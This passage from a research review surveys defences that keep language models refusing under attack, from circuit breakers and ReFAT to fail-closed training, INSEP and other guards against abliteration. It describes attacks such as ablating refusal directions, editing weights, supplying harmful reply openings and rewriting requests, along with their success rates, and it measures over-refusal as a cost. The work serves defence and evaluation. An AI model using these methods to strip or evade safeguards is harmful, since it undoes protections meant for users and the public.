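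The defence lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The researchers estimated that, in some cases, most of the replies their automatic judge counted as successful attacks were false alarms, so the true success rates may be lower. They also found prompts by hand that still broke the defence.

### Rerouting the activations behind harmful output

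In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed circuit breakers, which alter the activations that occur while a model writes harmful text so that it can't continue coherently. This method doesn't train the model to refuse under attack. They argued that many different attacks must produce these activations, so developers could defend against them without anticipating each one.

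The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. For harmful text it minimises

L_s = max(0, cos(original activation, new activation)),

and for harmless text it minimises

L_r = ‖original activation − new activation‖.

The first loss, L_s, reaches zero when the new activation is at a right angle to the old one. For example, (3, 1) could become (1, −3), since 3×1 + 1×(−3) = 0. The second loss, L_r, penalizes changes to activations on harmless inputs. The weight on L_s falls steadily from a constant α to α/2, while the weight on L_r rises from zero to α/2, so training first disrupts the harmful activations and gradually shifts weight toward preserving the rest.

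Llama-3 would normally refuse the harmful requests in the training set, and its activations would reflect that refusal. The researchers therefore removed the requests and kept only the harmful replies, so that training disrupted the model's activations on harmful text. They also trained the model to preserve its activations on ordinary refusals.

With circuit breakers, the average attack success rate across ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% when the attacker supplied a harmful opening for the response, and from 19.3% to 3.5% under a multilingual attack. The success rate of manipulating the refusal direction fell from 91.2% to 8.7%, even though the training had not included that attack. This resistance makes sense because pushing the model out of refusal only moves it into activations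 that the training has disrupted.

Circuit breakers hardly changed conversational quality, but the refusal rate on harmless requests from real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. Protection depended on the harmful text used in training. When separate models were trained on six categories of harm, protection was strong within each category, and it extended to the other categories better when the training category was broad, such as illegal activities, than when it was narrow, such as cybercrime. Circuit breakers don't have to be trained on particular attacks, but they still need examples close to the output they should stop. The researchers limited their claims to conversations with a single request.

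Zou and colleagues measured a 9.6% success rate on Llama-3 for their version of an attack on the model's embeddings. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to the attack. Zou and colleagues had already called this type of attack unrealistically strong because it requires control over the model's internal numbers, and Schwinn accepts that the result may not carry over to text attacks. But Zou and colleagues had also claimed that their method withstood this type of attack, and their test greatly overestimated its robustness.

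### Training without the refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) disturbs a model's activations along the refusal direction during training. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) began by testing whether attacks with very different wording have similar effects inside a model. They compared three models' activations on harmful requests with those on the same requests disguised by four kinds of attack. In most layers, the disguises shifted the activations, on average, in a direction roughly opposite to the refusal direction.

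They then set the refusal component of the disguised requests back to its usual value for harmful ones, which stopped nearly all the attacks. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because restoring the component could block an attack that had worked in some other way. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests.

ReFAT computes the difference in means from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and recomputes it every four training steps because the weights keep changing. If H stands for the activations of a harmful request and R for their refusal component at each layer, the training minimises the average of

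−q log p(y | x, H − R) − (1 − q) log p(y | x, H) − log p(y′ | x′),

where q is the share of harmful examples on which the software removes the direction. The model must therefore learn to refuse from whatever other evidence of harm remains. Since ReFAT calculates its disturbance instead of searching for it, training needs only about 50% more forward runs of the model than ordinary refusal training. The researchers put its total cost at about a tenth of that of CAT or LAT.

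They tested the result on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The LAT row uses the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which was trained on different data.

| Training | Optimised string of tokens | Rewriting by another model | Refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
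| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

Training a model against one disturbance also protected it against others, but unevenly. ReFAT halved the success rate of optimised strings without training on them. CAT and LAT resisted those strings slightly better than ReFAT, but both often failed when the researchers ablated the refusal direction, which neither method had trained against. The pattern was the same on Gemma-7B, where ablation succeeded 92.8% of the time against the original model, 64.4% against the model trained with CAT and 18.8% against the one trained with ReFAT. A low attack success rate is therefore good evidence of robustness to the tested disturbances and similar ones, but much weaker evidence of robustness to others.

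ReFAT did little harm to Llama-3's general performance. The model's MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 65.2%, and it answered 97.6% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 97.2% before ReFAT training.

Some of the remaining failures came from optimised strings that led the model to answer in a language other than English or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues noted that this language was very unlike the harmless requests they had used to compute the direction. They recommended a more varied set of requests, which would be a modest change, but didn't test it. Coalson and Hong later left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

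*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduced DeepRefusal, a successor to ReFAT. Its developers tried updating the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, but the new directions were unstable and often failed to switch refusal on and off. They therefore chose one direction before training and kept it. The risk of a fixed direction is that the model may come to rely on a different one as its weights change.

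As Coalson and Hong describe it, DeepRefusal ablates the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions during training, and adds harmful openings like those of Qi and colleagues. Because the ablation is random, the signal often disappears at one layer but survives at others, so the model can learn to restore it. It could not practise this if the signal were always missing everywhere. The harmful openings give the model practice at recovering when a response has already begun harmfully.

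In Coalson and Hong's tests, DeepRefusal lowered the average attack success rate on all five models, but prompts rewritten by another model still succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 26% of the time. ReFAT and DeepRefusal both train a model to keep refusing when one direction is removed at a time, so neither directly prepares it to lose several at once.

### Steering toward refusal without retraining

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and push the activations toward refusal while the model writes its reply. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Always Refuse*. Their steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe requests, taken at the first token of the reply. Layer 20 separated the two groups best, so they added the vector there during the first few steps of each reply.

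Their formula subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one, the reverse of the order that Arditi and colleagues used to induce refusal. The two-page abstract doesn't explain the difference. Anyone reproducing the method would need to know the sign and strength of the vector actually added.

The test set contained 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written in a similar style. Over the whole set, the attack success rate fell from 51.9% to 31.3%. A system prompt asking the model to behave responsibly lowered it only to 47.3%. The refusal rate on the harmful requests rose from 45.1% to 68.6%. The abstract gives these results as relative changes, a gain of about 52% in refusals and a cut of about 40% in attack success.

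Refusals of the harmless requests rose from 5.2% to 7.1% (from 11 to 15 of 210 requests), but the sample is too small to measure the increase precisely. The experiment also used a fixed collection of prompts, not attacks designed against the steered model, so an attacker who adapted to the steering might succeed more often.

Steering is easy to add, and an operator can change its strength or turn it off without retraining, so it protects a model only where the operator's software applies it. It worked best when the harmful intent was explicit and failed more often on technical requests, such as those about chemical mixtures, where the same knowledge has legitimate uses. Borah and colleagues suspect that in those cases the refusal direction is too entangled with factual knowledge for one added vector to change the outcome.

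## Can refusal be spread over several independent directions?

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to keep refusing when one refusal direction is removed. Coalson and Hong trained models to keep refusing with up to ten removed. In engineering, a fail-open system lets everything through when one part breaks, while a fail-closed system blocks everything, like an electric lock that stays shut in a power cut. Coalson and Hong argue that current models fail open, because suppressing a single direction is enough to get harmful answers, and that training should make them fail closed.

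### Evidence that models fail open

The researchers first repeated the ablation experiment of Arditi and colleagues on four models. Before ablation, the models gave harmful answers to between 1.0% and 2.5% of 200 undisguised harmful requests. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised the rate to 60.0% for Gemma-2-9B, 66.5% for Llama-2-7B, 91.0% for Gemma-2-2B and 92.0% for Llama-3-8B.

They then disguised the requests with six kinds of attack and measured how strongly the direction showed in the activations. All six reduced its strength, by up to 83%. *Centered Ablation* (2026) similarly reports that eight disguises shifted the activations in quite different ways but all lowered the refusal component.

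An attack can reduce a model's activation along the refusal direction but succeed for another reason. Coalson and Hong tested this in one Gemma-2-9B model trained to recover from harmful openings. An attack that scrambles the request reduced the activation by 96.4% and succeeded 82.0% of the time. When they restored the activation while the model wrote its reply, the success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same size left the rate at 80.0%, so a disturbance of that size wasn't enough by itself to stop the attack. But like the similar test by Yu and colleagues, this experiment doesn't prove that the attack succeeded because it reduced the activation.

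### Ten rounds of removal and retraining

Training runs in rounds of three steps:

1. Find a direction whose ablation makes the current model answer harmful requests.
2. Build an operator that removes this direction and all the earlier ones from the activations.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while the operator is active, and to behave as before on harmless ones.

For the first step, the researchers use the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues, but start it from the difference in means. They discard candidates that lie within the span of the earlier directions (the set of all their combinations) and keep the best of the rest. This condition is very weak, because a candidate passes if the part of it outside the span is longer than 0.00001, so it can differ from an earlier direction by less than a thousandth of a degree. The retraining therefore has to push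 the directions apart. Once a model can refuse without the earlier directions, removing a near copy of one should no longer stop it from refusing.

The second step takes some care because the directions are generally not at right angles. Suppose r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is h = (2, 1, 1). Removing r₁ leaves (0, 1, 1), which still has a component of 0.6×0 + 0.8×1 = 0.8 along r₂, so the model could still use r₂. Removing r₂ next leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 1), which once again has a component along r₁, this time −0.48.

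The solution is to replace the directions with perpendicular ones that have the same span. The part of r₂ at a right angle to r₁ is (0, 0.8, 0), which scales to (0, 1, 0). Removing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) from h leaves (0, 0, 1), which has no component along r₁, r₂ or any combination of them. If the columns of a matrix Q hold the perpendicular directions for the current round, the operator is

h′ = h − QQᵀh.

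The software applies it at every layer and token when the model processes a harmful training example. For a harmful request x with refusal y, and a harmless request x′ with reply y′, the third step minimises the average of

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, with the span removed) + λ Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p).

The second sum runs over the tokens of y′ and compares the original model's next-token probabilities, p₀, with the new model's, p. The KL divergence, Σ p₀ log(p₀/p), is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. Nothing is removed on harmless requests, so this term preserves ordinary behaviour. Without it (λ = 0), Gemma-2-2B had an attack success rate of 0.1% but answered only 40.8% of harmless requests. With λ = 2, the attack success rate was 1.8% and the model answered 94.5% of harmless requests. The researchers settled on λ = 1.

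In most cases, the original model generated the replies it was then trained on, both refusals and ordinary answers. Training Gemma-2-2B on replies from other sources nearly doubled the attack success rate, perhaps because the model was also learning an unfamiliar style.

Each of the ten rounds produces a version of the model, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest attack success rate on 50 separate harmful requests. They measured that rate with five of the six attacks used in the final comparison, which gives their method some advantage, though they had prepared those attacks against the original models, not the trained ones. Each weight update takes about two forward and two backward runs of the model, compared with eleven of each for CAT and LAT.

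### Comparison with other defences

Coalson and Hong tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. They compared their method with recovery training (which teaches a model to refuse even after its response has started harmfully), CAT, LAT and DeepRefusal. Three of the six attacks ran a new search against each defended model. The table gives averages over the five models.

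| Training | Attack success rate | XSTest requests answered | Ordinary requests answered | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 6.6 |
| Recovery training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% | 6.3 |

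Among the defences, fail-closed training had the lowest attack success rate and best preserved ordinary behaviour. Its clearest advantage was against attacks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. These attacks succeeded at most 4.0% of the time on any fail-closed model, while every other defence had at least one model on which they succeeded at least 17.5% of the time.

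The other margins are less certain. Most of recovery training's 11.1% comes from Gemma-2-9B, where the attacks succeeded 39.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.0% on the other four models. Fail-closed training and LAT differ by only 0.44 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.051), and LAT had the lower average attack success rate on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B.

That significance test resampled the requests, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites earlier work on fine-tuning in which safety scores varied surprisingly with chance and trivial changes in procedure.

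The scrambling attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on the fail-closed Gemma-2-9B, down from 82.0% on the original. LAT and DeepRefusal both cut its success rate to zero on the same model. The researchers suggest that Gemma may be capable enough to decode the scrambled text, but the attack succeeded only 3.0% of the time on the larger Qwen model.

The over-refusal result also calls for caution. Fail-closed models answered 88.5% of requests, averaged over ordinary and XSTest requests, compared with 70.5 to 77.8% for the other defences. Nearly all of this difference comes from XSTest, where the researchers tested only 50 requests per model. The fail-closed Llama-3 answered 46 of its 50, which is consistent with a true rate of about 81 to 97%.

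Fail-closed training used 200 other requests from XSTest, so the models had trained on requests similar to those in the test. The other defences came from published models or official training recipes, which may not have included such requests. On Llama-2, the fail-closed model answered only 46% of the XSTest requests, fewer than the original model (72%) or the DeepRefusal version (60%).

A further test on Granite-4.1-8B, a newer model from IBM, shows the trade-off between robustness and over-refusal. DeepRefusal had a slightly lower attack success rate than the fail-closed model, 0.7% against 1.9%, but it answered only 38% of the XSTest requests, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

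### Do the directions back each other up?

To test whether fail-closed training had produced redundancy, the researchers ablated its directions on Llama-3-8B, first r₁, then r₁ and r₂, and so on. They did the same with a variant of the method that removes only the newest direction in each round. With all ten directions ablated, the attack success rate was 1% for the fail-closed model and 97% for the variant.

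This is a large difference, but the last round of fail-closed training removes the same ten directions as the test, while the variant never trains with more than one missing. The 1% result shows that the training worked on new requests, but not that the ten directions back each other up, because the refusals that remain after all ten are removed must come from something else.

Adding the directions one at a time tests more directly whether each can cause refusal. In Llama-3, five of the ten reduced compliance with harmless requests below 80%, and three of those reduced it below 10%, so several directions can each cause refusal. But five directions also reduced compliance below 80% in the variant, and its refusal still collapsed under ablation. Showing that a direction can cause refusal therefore doesn't show whether the model can refuse without it, as the cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues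 had already suggested.

The later directions are harder to interpret. The first five had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with Llama-3's activations on harmful requests, at least twice as high as on harmless ones. For directions six to ten, the similarity was close to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may lead the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that a search for single directions can't find. If so, the method does make refusal harder to remove, but not by spreading it over ten directions.

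The later rounds may also help because they provide more training. On Gemma-2-2B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 54.8% before training to 1.2% by the seventh round. The variant that removes one direction at a time controls for the amount of training, since it gets the same number of rounds, and its final attack success rate was about five times that of the full method. This is the best evidence that removing all the earlier directions together matters for attacks made of ordinary text, but it comes from one small model.

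The researchers also switched off individual neurons that seemed important for safety but not for ordinary tasks. In three of four original models, attacks then succeeded at least 85% of the time, while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. The fail-closed versions generally lost about 19% before attacks succeeded that often, so refusal was harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

### Attacks on the finished model

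An attacker who can alter activations could search the finished model for a new direction instead of using the ten from training. Coalson and Hong tested this on four models, with one newly computed direction at a time. On three of them, the attack succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. On Llama-3, the new difference in means had no effect, but a direction found by optimisation succeeded 17.0% of the time, far more often than ablating all ten old directions. In the same test, the success rate was 16.0% against recovery training and 13.5% against CAT, neither of which trains against ablation.

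Coalson and Hong don't report the harder test of searching for several new directions and removing them together, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with the original Gemma-2-2B.

The text attacks also don't take account of how the defence works. Three of them search for text that makes the defended model give a harmful or agreeable reply, but they don't target the refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that this can be done. They optimised strings of tokens both to lower one independent direction and to produce an agreeable reply, and the strings succeeded 36% of the time. An attack on all the active directions of a fail-closed model would test the central claim much more directly than the six general attacks do.

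Fail-closed training gave uneven protection when someone supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable reply to a harmful request. The average attack success rate fell from 49.6% on the original models to 21.7% on the fail-closed ones. Three of the five fail-closed models stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama-3, which had resisted the six main attacks best, gave harmful answers 83.5 to 87.5% of the time. The training varies which directions are available, but its examples always begin the reply with a refusal, so it doesn't teach the model to stop once a harmful reply has started.

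Attacks that tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request still succeeded 14% of the time on the fail-closed Llama-2 and 12% of the time on the fail-closed Gemma-2-2B, down from 98% and 82%. DeepRefusal did worse on Llama-2 (24%) and better on Gemma (8%). Three tests with encoded or distorted text are less informative, because these attacks succeeded only 1.3% of the time even on the original models.

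All of these results come from the group that designed the method. Its code is public, so others can repeat the training and design their own attacks. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, and say that refusal in such models may work differently.

### One cause upstream of many directions

Two directions are linearly independent if neither is a multiple of the other, but they can still fail together. If every refusal direction responds to the same earlier signal that the request is harmful, an attack that hides the harm will suppress them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

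A simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose an attack defeats the model's recognition of harm with probability c. Otherwise, it suppresses each of n refusal directions independently with probability q. The chance that refusal fails completely is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

If q is 0.5 and c is 0, five directions reduce the chance of failure to about 3%. If c is 0.1, five directions reduce it to about 13%, and ten reduce it to about 10%. Adding more refusal directions cannot bring it below c.

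There is fairly good evidence that many models have such an earlier signal. One candidate is the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues identified, though in Llama-2 and Qwen2, adding it caused refusal much less often than adding the refusal direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model, harmful and harmless requests separate most clearly in a middle layer. In that model, the change that accompanies refusal grows through the later layers, in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that separates the requests.

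The pattern does not hold in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines what refusal responds to in four models. Interventions showed that refusal depends on a harm signal in one model, and correlations suggested the same in a second. In the third, refusal responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

The first five directions in the fail-closed Llama-3 that Coalson and Hong tested could depend on a common signal, since three attacks lowered the activations of all five. Optimised strings lowered each by 10 to 15%. The other two attacks lowered the first two directions by 53 to 58% and the next three by 25 to 45%, and these uneven falls suggest that a common signal isn't the only influence. Some directions always stayed active, as Coalson and Hong emphasise, which may explain why the model still refused.

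Their examples of failure support this, though they show only one case per attack. Under an optimised string, the fail-closed Gemma-2-9B often began to comply and then switched to refusing, so it had apparently still detected the harm. When another model had rewritten the request to obscure its purpose, Gemma didn't seem to detect the harm, and more refusal directions would not help with that.

However, fail-closed training may also improve the model's recognition of harm. The operator removes directions at every layer, including those where the harm signal forms. If a removed direction carries part of that signal, the model may have to learn other ways of detecting harm. The researchers suggest that this broadens the range of concepts the model treats as harmful. That would explain why the method did so well against rewritten requests, which rely most on hiding their purpose.

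*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), a study of how models use supplied text, treats near-perpendicular directions as weak evidence of independence. It also adds one direction while continuously removing the other, and checks whether the first keeps its effect. A similar experiment could help decide between these accounts of refusal. Researchers could suppress the harmfulness direction in a fail-closed model and check whether activation along all the refusal directions drops too. If it does, the model's several refusal mechanisms all depend on a single mechanism for detecting harm.

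### How far can the automated judge be trusted?

All the attack success rates in the main comparison depend on one automated judge, the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Coalson and Hong chose it for its reported agreement with human judgments but did not have people check its labels for their own models' responses.

Two studies of this classifier reach very different results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares it with human votes on 596 replies. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, so the choice of judge alone could change a reported success rate severalfold.

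*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels of replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On samples split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to undisguised requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

The first study used the classifier's own validation set. In the second, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the second study's figures describe performance on hard cases, not average performance. Neither study tested models with defences like those in the table.

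False alarms matter most when success rates are low. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and only 1% of all replies are harmful, about half of its alarms are false. Fail-closed training and LAT differ by only 0.44 points, so a half-point difference in their false-alarm rates could explain the whole gap. Such a difference is plausible because the judge's false-alarm rate may depend on the style of refusal. Fail-closed models refuse in much the same words as the original models, while CAT, LAT and DeepRefusal tend to give shorter or off-topic refusals.

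Attacks with many tries inflate the success rate further, because an attack counts as a success if even one of thousands of replies is wrongly judged harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem especially serious for repeated random variations, so the 12% and 14% in that test may be too high.

Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack on two older Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet. A rule-based judge scored the attack at 24% on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%.

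The advantage against rewritten requests is too large for small errors of this kind to explain, but it also deserves a check. One printed example of a successful attack on DeepRefusal is the opening of a fantasy story about a small town under a green sky, which is hard to see as harmful. Across the five models, the judge flagged 23 of 1,000 replies from fail-closed models under this attack, and 93 to 177 of 1,000 for each of the other defences. People could read all 523 flagged replies.

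## Can refusal survive when someone can edit the model's weights?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, limit how many each user sends, watch for misuse and close accounts. It has none of these controls over an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights and then alter activations while the model runs, edit the weights permanently or train the model further. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with unlimited computing time who works offline, where the developer can't see failed attempts. The developer has to settle on a defence before release, and an attacker who gets past it once can share the edited copy with others.

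The usual way to remove refusal, known as abliteration, is to edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along an estimated refusal direction. Free software now automates this edit, so it takes little expertise. Researchers have proposed several defences that a developer could apply before release. One changes how refusals are worded, another disguises the refusal signal, and a third shrinks the difference that the attacker measures.

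### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, uniform refusals are easy to remove because they leave a concentrated trace in the activations. They had GPT-4o write "extended refusals" to 4,289 harmful requests, each of which gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers, then tested them on 550 other harmful questions.

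| Model | Refused before removal | Refused after removal | Coherent replies after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusal | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusal | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusal | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

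Refusal rates fell by about 80 percentage points in the original models and by at most 9 in the retrained ones. The retraining did little harm, since every reply stayed coherent and MMLU scores fell by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Most of the damage came from editing the weights to remove refusal, which cut the retrained Llama's MMLU score from 46.4% to 41.8%. This affects the attacker rather than ordinary users, who have the unedited model.

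The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted some incoherent replies as refusals. Even if it miscounted every incoherent reply this way, the edited Llama would still have refused about 82% of the questions, so miscounting can't explain the result.

It is less clear why the method works. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that removal shrank the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 13% in the retrained one. They take this as evidence that refusal had become more spread out. But after removal, the distance was smaller in the retrained Llama than in the original Llama (61.0 against 83.3), and the retrained model still refused far more often, so the distance can't be the whole explanation.

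Brugere and colleagues describe the method as spreading refusal over token positions. That seems plausible, since the model now declines partway through its reply instead of in the first few words. The researchers mainly compare their models with the originals, not with models trained on short refusals to the same requests, so some of the benefit may come from the additional refusal training. They also test only one way of removing refusal.

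### Disguising the refusal signal

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) presents AMRA, a method that edits the model's weights without further training. At each chosen layer, AMRA finds the main directions that distinguish harmful from harmless requests and replaces them with random vectors, called aliases. It then adjusts the later weights that take the changed activations as input, so that their outputs stay nearly the same.

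For one refusal direction r, of length one, and an alias a, the edit changes an activation h to

h′ = h + (r·h)(a − r).

Suppose r is (1, 0) and a is (0, 0.5). A harmful request's activation of (3, 1) becomes (0, 2.5), and a harmless one of (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.5). The model no longer uses the old direction, but the gap between the two requests has moved from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and an attacker could find it by computing a new difference in means. Any protection therefore probably depends on using different aliases in different parts of the network, so that no single direction captures them all.

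Truong reports that AMRA raised the refusal score after removal by 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points on Gemma-2-9B. These are points on a score that the paper doesn't define, not percentage points, and the reported scores range from about −18 to 10. On Llama, removal lowered the score from 10.03 to 5.69 without AMRA and from 10.24 to 7.85 with it. On Gemma, AMRA raised the score after removal from −16.01 to −1.31, but Truong acknowledges that the attack still partly succeeds.

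The paper also gives rates of harmful answers, but these are 2% or less even for the undefended models, so they were evidently measured before removal. They don't show how many harmful requests the models would answer afterwards.

The method lowered Llama's score on a school mathematics test slightly, from 70.2% to 68.8%, but it lowered Gemma's from 56.2% to 33.6%, a large loss for partial protection. Truong tested one kind of removal and notes that more advanced searches might get around the aliases. The method is also useless for a model whose original weights are already public, because an attacker can edit those instead.

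### Shrinking the difference that attackers measure

INSEP, short for "inseparability", trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate. At each layer, Brugere and colleagues compute the difference in means at the last token of the request and measure how far each activation extends along it. They then calculate

d = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance).

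If the averages are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, d is 4. Halving every activation would leave d at 4, so the model can't lower d just by scaling down its activations. d falls only if the gap between the averages shrinks relative to the spread around them.

At every step, the software takes 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and selects the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. Training then minimises

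λ_d d/d₀ + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P,

where d₀ is the starting value of d and the λs are weights. R is small when the model reproduces its original refusals, and C is small when it reproduces its original answers to harmless requests. P rewards refusing after someone has supplied an agreeable opening, as in the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. Without such terms, a model could lower d by ceasing to distinguish harm at all.

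The separability term accounted for about half of INSEP's protection against weight editing. On Qwen2.5-7B, a standard weight edit gave the original model a harm score of 0.80, on a scale from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (the most). INSEP lowered the score to 0.05, while the same training without the separability term lowered it to 0.38.

The researchers compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defence three times per model where they could, and tested it against four kinds of weight edit and one attack that supplies an agreeable opening for the model's reply. The earlier defences included ART, which trains refusal to persist after an estimated direction is removed, and Booster, which was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

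A low harm score can also come from a broken model, so they calculated a combined score:

(1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of the original MMLU score kept).

Directness is the share of replies that actually address the request. The table gives averages over the models.

| Defence | Harm score (lower is better) | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
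| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 |
| No defence | 0.499 | 0.469 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 |

On six of the eight models, another defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but each time that defence had damaged the model. For example, LAT nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.2-1B but made it refuse 86% of harmless requests. AMRA's combined score was low because the models gave incoherent and evasive replies. However, the benchmark's main comparison may have put AMRA at a disadvantage by using default settings, since Truong had tuned it separately for each model.

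ReFAT did worse here than no defence, which is surprising because Yu and colleagues found that it resisted ablation much better than CAT or LAT. Coalson and Hong had been unable to reproduce ReFAT reliably, so the problem may be the new implementation rather than the method.

INSEP's lead looks too large to come from the choice of settings alone. After a search over 100 versions of each of five methods, the best rival on Qwen2.5-7B had a combined score of 0.763. INSEP scored 0.776 on the same model even when only the attack that hurt it most was counted. But INSEP's designers also built the benchmark, which doesn't compare INSEP with extended refusal or fail-closed training.

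### The difference has to remain somewhere

INSEP reduces the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests only along an estimated direction at the last token of the request. To refuse only harmful requests, the model must still keep a difference somewhere in its activations. If both kinds of request produced the same activations at every token, no later layer could distinguish them, and the model would refuse both equally often.

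Refusal can survive an attacker who relies on the difference in means between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suppose one number in the activation is 2 for half of the harmful requests, −2 for the other half, and 0 for every harmless one. Both averages are 0, so the attacker finds nothing, but the model can still refuse correctly with the rule "refuse if the number is more than 1 away from zero". If the attacker finds this number in some other way and sets it to 0 for every request, refusal stops, because the model has no backup signal.

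Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B support part of this picture. Before training, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along the estimated direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about the level of chance. But along another direction that also accounts for how the activations vary, it was still 99.9%.

This other direction doesn't seem to control refusal. When Brugere and colleagues removed it from the defended model, the harm score was 0.036, almost the same as after removing the usual direction (0.032). In the original model, it already separated the requests at the first layer, so it probably reflects their topic or wording.

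Nobody has yet identified what carries refusal in the defended model, so it is hard to judge how well refusal is hidden. An attacker who also searched the four tokens before the last one raised the worst harm score to 0.328, compared with 0.795 on the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered that score to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150. Most of the tests used attack prompts similar to INSEP's training prompts. In a test with a separate collection of prompts, the harm score stayed at 0.033, which suggests that the defence doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of prompts.

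The researchers did not test INSEP against an attacker who optimises a new direction against the finished model, the kind of search that partly broke Coalson and Hong's fail-closed Llama-3. INSEP's good results against directions computed from averages may therefore overstate its resistance to such an attack.

### How later training erases refusal

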